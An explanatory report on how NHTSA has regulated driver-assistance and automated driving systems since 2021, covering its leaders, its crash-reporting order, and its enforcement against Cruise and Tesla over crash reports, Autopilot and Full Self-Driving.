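# NHTSA's leaders and the regulation of automated driving since 2021

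## What the agency can do, and who has led it since 2021

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicle safety in the US. It writes the safety rules for new vehicles, oversees recalls, and runs campaigns against drunk driving and other causes of crashes. Most of this work concerns cars with human drivers. But carmakers now sell cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, and robotaxis carry paying passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. NHTSA has to judge whether these vehicles are safe.

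In June 2021 the agency issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving driving software. Five people have run NHTSA since then, but the Senate confirmed only two of them.

### The agency's powers

NHTSA's authority over vehicles comes from the Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress first passed in 1966. In his March 2026 speech *National AV Safety Forum*, the current administrator, Jonathan Morrison, describes the agency's two main jobs under the Act as setting minimum standards for vehicles and overseeing defects.

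The standards are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules on equipment such as brakes, tires, headlights and windshields. The Act requires each standard to be objective and practicable and to include a repeatable test, as Morrison explained in *SAE Government/Industry Meeting*, a January 2026 speech. Writing or changing a standard takes seven years on average. Many existing tests are designed around a human driver. The braking standard, for example, measures how far a car travels after a set force is applied to a foot pedal.

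Under the US system of self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA does not check the vehicles before they go on sale. In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold.

This matters for automated driving because no federal standard yet measures how well software drives. Morrison said in a *CES* speech, also in January 2026, that a vehicle that meets all the applicable standards can go onto public roads. A company can therefore take an ordinary car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, add software that does all the driving, and deploy it without federal approval, though some states, including California, require permits. The company needs NHTSA's permission only if the vehicle fails a standard, for instance because it has no brake pedal. That permission, called a Part 555 exemption, covers a limited number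 of vehicles.

Most federal control over driving software therefore comes after deployment, through the agency's second job, policing safety defects. A flaw in a vehicle's design, construction or performance is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the technology. The manufacturer must then recall the affected vehicles, which means telling owners and providing a remedy. For software, the remedy is often an over-the-air update, so owners may not have to take a recalled car in for repair.

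NHTSA can open a defect investigation to find out whether such a flaw exists. If it doubts that a past recall fixed the problem, it can open a recall query. It can also open an audit query to check whether a company has met its legal duties, such as reporting crashes on time or certifying its vehicles properly.

All of this depends on information that the companies hold. The Act lets NHTSA demand records and reports from them, and the agency used that power to issue its 2021 order. Without that power, NHTSA would have to learn about software failures largely from drivers' complaints and the news.

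### Who is doing the driving

Engineers and regulators sort driving technology into six levels defined by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 0, the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, but the human must watch the road and step in when needed. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions, such as slow highway traffic, and the human may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within set conditions, such as a single mapped city. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person could.

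The important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver, however long the car goes without help. From Level 3 upward, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which is the driver whenever it is on. In the *CES* speech, Morrison said that the human is the driver in a car with driver assistance, "regardless of branding". This is relevant to Tesla, whose Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems despite their names.

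The levels specify who is supposed to be driving. They do not measure how well the system drives or determine who pays after a crash, which is mostly a matter of state law. But they affect what an investigator needs to ask. With a Level 2 system, much depends on whether the car keeps its human driver attentive. With an ADS, there may be no human to take over, so the investigator needs to ask whether the software itself drives safely.

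### Confirmed and acting heads

The president nominates NHTSA's administrator, and the Senate votes on the nomination. When the post is empty, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows an acting head to serve temporarily. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, explains the rules in its *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*. The "first assistant" to the vacant office takes over by default, but the president may choose certain other officials instead. The limit is usually 210 days, or 300 if the vacancy falls around a new president's inauguration, and time while a nomination is before the Senate doesn't count toward it. An acting head can use the powers of the office but, unlike a Senate-confirmed administrator, is subject to this time limit.

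NHTSA had no confirmed administrator for most of the period from January 2017 to September 2025. Steven Cliff, the only one confirmed, held the office for 95 days, from 9 June to 12 September 2022, which is just over three months out of about 104. *Driving Into 2026*, a law-firm review of the agency (Grigorian, 2025), counts five months of confirmed leadership, but it seems to count every calendar month from May to September 2022.

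| Leader | Legal position | In charge | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Cliff | Acting head, later 16th administrator | Early 2021 to September 2022 (as administrator from 9 June 2022) | California air regulator |
| Ann Carlson | Acting administrator | 12 September 2022 to 26 December 2023 | Law professor, then NHTSA chief counsel |
| Sophie Shulman | Deputy administrator "performing the duties" of administrator | December 2023 to January 2025 | Transportation Department policy official |
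| Peter Simshauser | Chief counsel; acting administrator by one account | January to September 2025 | Chief legal officer of Motional |
| Jonathan Morrison | 17th administrator | Since September 2025 | NHTSA chief counsel, then Apple lawyer |

The agency still acted during the vacancies. It issued the 2021 crash-reporting order under one acting head, and under another, Tesla agreed to recall more than 2 million vehicles in 2023. The turnover probably does more to hinder new standards. If a rule takes seven years on average, none of these leaders has served long enough to see one through from start to finish.

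### Cliff and Carlson

Cliff is an atmospheric chemist who came to NHTSA in early 2021 from the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. He was acting head when the agency issued the Standing General Order that June, and he said crash reporting would help find safety problems quickly and give the public confidence in federal oversight. President Biden nominated him in October 2021 and resubmitted the nomination after it lapsed at the end of the year. The Senate confirmed Cliff by voice vote in May 2022. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Needs a New Chief With Road Deaths at 20-Year High*, part of the delay was due to Senator Rick Scott, who held up several transportation nominees for months. Cliff left that September to run the California board.

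Carlson, the agency's chief counsel, took over. She was an environmental law professor on leave from the University of California, Los Angeles. She gave her general view of automated driving in testimony to Congress on 13 December 2023 (*United States House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure’s Subcommittee on Highways*). "Innovation and safety must go hand in hand," she said, because a strong safety culture builds public trust in the technology. She also listed the year's enforcement: 40 defect investigations opened, 28 closed, and more than 900 recalls of vehicles and equipment. When she left the agency the next month, she told a reporter that it had the people and knowledge to regulate high-tech vehicles, according to AP's *Departing US road safety chief says agency has the people and knowhow* (2024).

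Biden sent Carlson's nomination as administrator to the Senate in March 2023 and withdrew it on 30 May, after every Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee had opposed it. A White House official told Fox News that withdrawing was Carlson's decision. She kept running the agency, and in September the committee's 13 Republicans wrote to Biden that this was illegal (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023).

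The senators relied on a Vacancies Act rule that someone nominated for a vacant post cannot also be its acting head unless they served as first assistant for at least 90 days of the year before the vacancy. At NHTSA, the first assistant is the deputy administrator. Biden had nominated Carlson, who had been chief counsel during that year, not deputy. The senators cited a 2017 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. SW General*, which applied the rule to anyone nominated for any vacant office. They added that the bar must continue after a nomination is withdrawn, because otherwise a president could withdraw a nominee who was about to lose and then make the same person acting head. They concluded that everything Carlson did as acting administrator was void and that no successor could ratify it.

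The administration said much less in public. When Carlson stepped down, a department spokesperson told Fox News (2023) that her time as acting head "was time limited under the Vacancies Reform Act". This seems to refer to a different part of the statute, which provides that "the person may continue to serve as the acting officer" for up to 210 days after a president withdraws a first nomination, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's website for official publications. Counting 210 days from the withdrawal of Carlson's nomination on 30 May gives 26 December 2023, the day she stepped down. On this reading, she served lawfully and left when the law required.

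The senators had the stronger case on whether Carlson could serve. The 210-day clause limits how long an acting officer may stay, while the rule about nominees limits who may be one at all. GAO reads the two together to mean that the extra time is for an acting officer who is not the nominee or who fits one of the listed exceptions, and Carlson's career fits none of those exceptions.

The senators' claim that all her actions were void goes further than the rule, which covers only duties that a statute or regulation requires the holder of the vacant office to perform. Much of an agency's work falls outside that. Their complaint was about NHTSA's fuel economy standards, which they saw as a mandate for electric cars, and their letter did not mention automated driving. In October 2023 the Senate rejected an attempt by Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, to block her from continuing.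 Cruz's side protested the vote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democrats Vote to Keep In Place Radical, Senate-Rejected Highway Safety Nominee*.

### Shulman and Simshauser

Carrier Management (2023) reported that Shulman, the deputy administrator, would follow Carlson as acting administrator. But NHTSA's 2024 leadership page describes her as "performing the duties of the NHTSA Administrator", which is a different status. Biden had made no second nomination, so the time allowed for any acting head had run out when Carlson's did. GAO's decision *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that two officials with a similar title at the federal disaster agency were not acting heads, so the Vacancies Act, which sets the time limit, did not govern their appointments. Shulman's title was probably also meant to avoid that limit.

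The agency's approach during her tenure is clearest in a proposal it published on 15 January 2025, days before the change of president. As Grigorian describes it, the proposal would have let companies volunteer for a program of data reporting, independent assessment and continuing oversight of their automated vehicles.

Simshauser joined NHTSA as chief counsel that same month. He had been the chief legal officer of Motional, a joint venture developing driverless vehicles, which the agency regulates. Chaney writes in a law-firm post that Simshauser served as acting administrator until Morrison's confirmation. His official NHTSA biography, *Peter Simshauser*, lists him only as chief counsel, though it credits him with leading the work on a federal framework for automated vehicles from his arrival. In April 2025, as the agency loosened its reporting and exemption rules, he told the industry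 in a Department of Transportation statement that the changes would let it "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process, while still advancing safety". According to Grigorian, buyouts, dismissals and retirements cut the agency's staff from about 780 to roughly 575 during 2025.

### Morrison

President Trump nominated Morrison in February 2025, and the Senate confirmed him on 18 September in a single vote on a large group of nominees. Morrison had been NHTSA's chief counsel from 2017 to 2021 and then a lawyer at Apple. At his July hearing, which Insurance Journal covered, he told senators that the agency "cannot sit back and wait for problems" with such a new technology and should write rules for it. He also said the rules should not impose undue costs or hold back innovation. He argued that the benefits of automated vehicles depend on consumer trust, which has to rest on safety.

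In March 2026, Morrison said that public trust depends on public safety, "and this requires a cop on the beat." In his *SAE ATS Keynote* that summer, he called his approach "deliberate urgency", meaning quick progress that never puts safety second. He told developers that it was up to them whether their technology succeeded or turned out to be a passing fad.

Carlson had made much the same link between innovation, safety and trust. But Morrison differs from his predecessors on what the agency should do besides enforcement. He has said the Biden administration concentrated on enforcement and research and did less on policy. He wants to remove old design requirements, allow vehicles without manual controls onto the market, and eventually set a standard for how well an ADS must drive.

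Morrison's earlier record worries some safety advocates. Michael Brooks directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that favors strict regulation. In *Trump's auto safety pick promises rapid self-driving deployment* (Laing, 2025), Brooks said that while Morrison was chief counsel, NHTSA rolled back safety standards and halted Obama-era investigations of carmakers using autonomous technology. "We think it is reasonable to expect more of the same," he said. His published remarks do not name the standards or investigations, so the charge is hard to check. A chief counsel also advises on such decisions but does not necessarily make them.

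Morrison describes those years differently. In his *NHTSA ADS Workshop Opening Remarks* in late 2025, he said that neither the technology nor the agency's understanding of it had been mature enough at the time to think about how to regulate. He thinks research has since changed that, and he now wants "guidance and, yes, regulation".

The car industry welcomed Morrison. John Bozzella, who heads the main lobby group for the large carmakers, said he had "the right background" for the job. Rosemary Shahan, a consumer advocate who had dealt with Morrison when he lobbied for California's car dealers, told Insurance Journal that he was very smart and knew the industry well. But she said Trump would ultimately determine how aggressive the agency would be.

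## Making companies report crashes

Before June 2021, carmakers already had to tell NHTSA about some deaths and injuries under its early warning reporting rules. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in 2026, explain why those rules worked poorly for driving software. Companies reported once a quarter, and they had to report a death only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system. A company that ran robotaxis without building them did not have to report at all. By the time NHTSA heard of a crash, it could be too late to examine it closely.

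NHTSA argued in its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) that the Vehicle Safety Act is preventive, so the search for defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur." It also warned that drivers may rely too heavily on a Level 2 system, and that misuse a company could have foreseen may itself point to a defect, which means a carmaker can't rule out a defect just by blaming the driver.

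NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (August 2021) only moved the paperwork to a new website. The amendments of April 2023 and April 2025 changed what companies report and how quickly.

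### The current rules

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the 106 companies now on its attached list, including carmakers such as Ford and Honda, suppliers of driving software and components, and operators of vehicles with an ADS. Private owners do not have to report crashes. If several listed companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

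The crash must have happened on a public road in the US, and the ADS or Level 2 system must have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. This window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control just before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. A company may have to report a crash even if the vehicle touched nothing but allegedly caused another car to crash, for example by braking suddenly.

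A company has five calendar days to report a crash with any of these outcomes:

- a death
- a person going to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deploying
- a vehicle needing a tow, if the crash involved a vehicle with an ADS

The outcome that triggers a report can affect any vehicle or person in the crash. For example, if a robotaxi runs into a car and only the other car's air bag deploys, the robotaxi company must report within five days.

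Companies must report less serious crashes only if they involve an ADS, and these reports are due by the 15th of the following month. A company must report such a crash if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000 or, whatever the damage, if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. The $1,000 threshold therefore mainly exempts minor crashes in which someone else hits the robotaxi.

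The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which may be well after the crash. Notice can come from any source, including the car's own data, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company can't wait to verify the facts before reporting. If it later learns something materially new about a crash it reported under the five-day deadline, it must update certain fields of the report by the middle of the following month.

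NHTSA publishes most of each report. A company may ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. It has to justify the request and mark the words in the narrative that it wants to protect. NHTSA tells companies to keep such requests narrow.

A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a total of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the company to the Justice Department, which can sue to make the company respond.

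### What the amendments changed

The deadlines have loosened with each substantive amendment.

| Crash | First version (2021) | Second version (2023) | Third version (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or harm to a vulnerable road user | One day | One day | Five days |
| Air bag deployment only | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | One day | Five days | Five days |
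| Tow-away only, Level 2 | One day | Five days | No report |
| Lesser ADS crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with an exception for some damage of $1,000 or less |

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company learns on 10 March of two crashes in which the driving system was engaged.

In the first case, a Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs a tow, but no air bag deploys and nobody is hurt. The second version of the order required the carmaker to report this crash by 15 March, but the third does not require a report.

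In the second case, a robotaxi hits a parked car and causes $600 of damage, with no injury, air bag deployment or tow. Under the second version, the company had to report the crash by 15 April. It must still do so under the third, despite the $1,000 threshold, because the robotaxi struck another vehicle. If a human driver had backed into the robotaxi and caused the same damage, the third version would require no report.

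NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that one-day reporting forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It adds that most companies also contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. This is a reasonable case for five days, though it depends partly on companies being candid without a formal report.

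The agency says it dropped other requirements to focus on the reports that had been most useful in its safety reviews. It kept the tow-away rule for ADS vehicles because their software has more control over the driving. For Level 2 cars, the agency loses some useful warnings. It may no longer hear about a low-speed crash in which a steering error only disables the car, though the same error could kill someone at high speed.

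The third amendment was part of a wider framework for automated vehicles, described in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Simshauser, who signed the amendment as chief counsel, used to work for Motional, one of the companies on the list.

NHTSA estimates that the reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the second version. It attributes the 39% drop to looser rules, companies' experience with the forms and its own better estimates. Elsewhere in the same filing it puts the decrease at 30,220.5 hours, which does not match its totals. Even the old figure averages only about 275 hours a year for each of the 114 companies then on the list, although the companies with the most crashes do much more of the work.

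The duty to report lasts until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third amendment on 24 April 2025. But NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the information. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalize a company for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks current approval. OMB last granted a three-year extension on 6 March 2023, and NHTSA did not give notice that it would seek another until 4 March 2026. It received 14 mostly supportive comments and published a second notice on 26 May that left the order unchanged. NHTSA calls the request a "reinstatement" at one point, which suggests that the old approval had lapsed. OMB does not appear to have announced a decision, but companies have kept filing reports.

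### What the reports can and cannot show

The reports help investigators learn of individual crashes and spot patterns that deserve a closer look, but they are much less useful for determining which system is safest.

NHTSA publishes the data on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which had charts and files through 15 May 2026 when last updated. For a typical year under the current rules, NHTSA expects first reports on about 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes, and it calls the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate. ADS operators have to report many minor crashes that Level 2 carmakers do not, so the higher ADS figure does not mean that ADS vehicles crash more.

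Comparing companies is also difficult, because they don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company has 200 crashes over a billion miles and another has 10 crashes over 10 million miles. The second company's crash rate is five times higher, but the public data would show only that it had fewer crashes.

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, found nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the Level 2 reports, about 85% of the industry's total. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) shows that Tesla's monthly count rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July. The narrower rules can't explain this increase, since they took effect a year earlier and removed crashes from the count. Heavier use of the software might explain it, and Lambert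 thinks Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's. Without mileage data, these reports can't show whether the software is becoming safer or more dangerous.

Tesla may also report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Some carmakers receive detailed data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others may not hear of it unless the owner contacts them. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, wrote in comments to NHTSA that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. Ford learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted the company. Ford had a program that collected data from its cars, but had not designed it to send crash data.

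Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for reportable crashes whenever they have the technical means. Under the current order, a company that collects less data has less to report, and the proposal would remove that incentive to collect less. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, saying that most of the changes commenters wanted would notably alter the order's scope.

The other big gap is in the crash narratives. Lambert found that Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. In nearly all its reports, Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was within the system's intended conditions. NHTSA investigators can read the full reports, so the redactions mainly prevent outsiders from checking the agency's work.

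Reporters have tried to fill the gap by matching the remaining details, such as the city, car model and time, with police statements and local news. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), in The Next Web, described two crashes that Electrek had identified this way. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Lambert matched four more fatal crashes from July 2026, which killed seven people. In one, a Tesla used for ridesharing turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland, killing both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the car. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on another three.

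Tesla's filings for the July crashes and the two freeway crashes list the system as "verified engaged". This is strong evidence that drivers were using it, but it does not establish that the software caused the deaths. The order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In the freeway cases, the software might have braked for no reason or stopped because the driver had become unresponsive. Tesla redacted the narratives, which could help distinguish these explanations.

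Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA could make more of these details public without rewriting the order. A company's request for confidentiality protects a field only until the agency's chief counsel rules on it, and redacting nearly every narrative seems inconsistent with the instruction to keep requests narrow.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

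The first major test of the order's enforcement involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The second version of the order was in force, so Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within one day and an update within ten. Both reports left out the dragging, which became widely known on 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it the full video, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later, the company stopped driverless operations nationwide.

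In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software, which had misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over when it should have stayed still.

NHTSA and Cruise settled the reporting case in a consent order, a binding agreement, on 30 September 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to submit a plan for complying with the standing crash-reporting order. For at least two years, it also had to give NHTSA extra information about its operations, including the miles its vehicles drove, which the standing order does not require any company to report. That November, Cruise admitted in a deal with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay another $500,000.

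The $1.5 million penalty was small for a company backed by General Motors, but not obviously lenient under the order. At the daily rate in the 2021 version, the penalty for two deficient reports left uncorrected for 30 days would be at most about $1.4 million. The criminal case and the loss of the California permits were probably a stronger warning to other companies. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the extra supervision had little time to work.

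The case also shows why redaction matters. Cruise left crucial information out of its account of what happened, and a company may ask to keep that account from the public. When it does, outsiders have little chance of noticing an omission.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002) into the timing of Tesla's crash reports on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) and announced it two days later (Shepardson, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, 2025). Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, when most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. It sent many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it, according to the query's opening summary (NHTSA, 2025).

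Whether Tesla broke the rules depends on when it received notice. If a faulty part stopped a car from sending its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash. If the data reached Tesla but its systems failed to flag it, the company has a weaker defense, because the order defines notice as information received in any form. NHTSA asked about both possibilities. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, the agency listed more than 100 suspect reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash.

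The agency also suspected that some crashes were missing from Tesla's reports. It had information about customers' claims of crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged that Tesla might not have reported. In a September letter, it demanded a list of any such crashes. On 10 October, NHTSA replaced the letter with a revised version, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which omits that demand. The agency instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data do not support, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people. It also moved the reply deadline from 6 to 21 November 2025.

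The potential penalty is far larger than Cruise's. If NHTSA found 100 violations lasting 90 days each, fines at the current daily rate would come to well over the $139 million maximum. Cruise settled within a year of its crash, but more than a year after opening this inquiry, the agency does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine.

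## Investigating defects and checking recalls

Crash reports are most useful when they help NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation find a defect and get the manufacturer to fix it. Since 2021 the office has opened several investigations into Tesla's driver assistance and the robotaxis of Alphabet's Waymo. Two of these investigations led to recalls that NHTSA later suspected had not solved the problem.

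### From first report to recall

A case can begin with crash reports, drivers' complaints or news stories, and anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate. The agency needs stronger evidence as a case goes on.

| Step | What NHTSA needs | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | A request with some supporting evidence | NHTSA grants or denies it |
| Preliminary evaluation | Signs of a possible defect | Closure or an engineering analysis |
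| Engineering analysis | Findings that justify deeper study | Closure or pressure for a recall |
| Recall order | Proof of a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | A recall, unless a court overturns the order |
| Recall query | Signs that a recall's remedy is inadequate | Closure or demands for a better remedy |

NHTSA needs little evidence to take the early steps toward a defect investigation. In September 2026, a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones and supplied three links to videos. Nobody had reported a crash, but the agency opened a file to decide whether to investigate, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

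An engineering analysis involves more technical testing, further demands for records and comparisons with other manufacturers. NHTSA usually finishes one within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the analysis as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. A company can recall its vehicles earlier, as Waymo did during a preliminary evaluation.

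If a company refuses to issue a recall, NHTSA can order one after hearing the company's side. The company can then fight the order in court, where the government has to prove the defect. Companies usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one, so a "voluntary" recall may follow months of pressure.

NHTSA can also close a case without a recall, as it did in July 2026 with its investigation of unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas. Three months earlier it had closed a case on a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla had sent out six updates to improve the feature. NHTSA cited the low number and severity of the incidents, but Electrek notes that the agency did not rule out a defect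 and could reopen the case.

That seems a sensible use of limited staff when nobody has been hurt. The drawback is that a company can change its software during an investigation without formally admitting a defect or notifying owners of a recall.

NHTSA also runs special crash investigations, which study individual crashes in detail. It has opened nearly 50 on Teslas since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports said the car had been using driver assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates crashes but can't order recalls, later confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*,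 2026).

### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation on 13 August 2021, while Cliff was acting head. Several Teslas using the system had hit emergency vehicles stopped in or beside the road (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and looked more broadly at whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive.

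Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report, sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to
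- 145 in which the car left the road on a slippery surface
- 111 in which the driver's own steering had inadvertently switched off Autopilot's steering, and the car left the road

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. A car traveling at 65 mph covers about 480 feet in that time. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second.

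These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the requirements were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It also criticized Tesla's system for switching off automatic steering when a driver adjusted the wheel. Other carmakers' systems paused and then resumed, so drivers could adjust the steering without having to turn the system back on. The agency added that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

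Tesla collects more crash data than most carmakers, which could make its system look worse. NHTSA said it had examined how the crashes happened rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash counts. It also found that Tesla's data missed many crashes, because the company mostly received data when an air bag or similar device had deployed. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an air bag deployment.

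The analysis makes a strong case that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It can't establish whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because NHTSA had no reliable crash rate for either.

After talks with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." The recall's software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from limited-access highways. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

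Despite the high completion rate, NHTSA questioned whether the update worked. It closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day, citing 20 crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left other, apparently related updates out of the recall.

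After a 28-month investigation, NHTSA under Carlson got Tesla to make a large recall. Three years later, the agency does not appear to have announced whether it considers the remedy adequate. Its query into that question has now lasted more than 31 months.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

EA26002 now seems to be the investigation closest to forcing a recall of Full Self-Driving (FSD). It began as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA upgraded it on 18 March 2026, under Morrison. By then it covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, including the fatal one. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents.

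FSD relies only on cameras to monitor the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust have impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver in time to take over. Because FSD is a Level 2 system, the driver must take control when the cameras fail.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either missed the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further such crashes, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 65 mph, a car is less than 100 feet from the obstacle one second before impact, and most drivers warned then would hit it before they could brake.

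Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. When the agency upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla told investigators that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This is weak support for the fix, because Tesla did not say that the update would have prevented those three, and its estimate implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. The company has since promoted another change, which it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that this change eliminates the problem with glare.

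There may also be more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is separately auditing late crash reports, and both problems make it harder to tell how often the software fails.

NHTSA next sent Tesla a long list of questions in a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how many miles Tesla's cars had driven in each mode since July 2024, which would help it compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asked why a 2024 update had changed the warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime.

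In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and web posts and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." In another, Tesla wrote that the system could drive in a whiteout. These posts matter to the defect case because drivers who believe them may be slower to take over when the cameras can't see.

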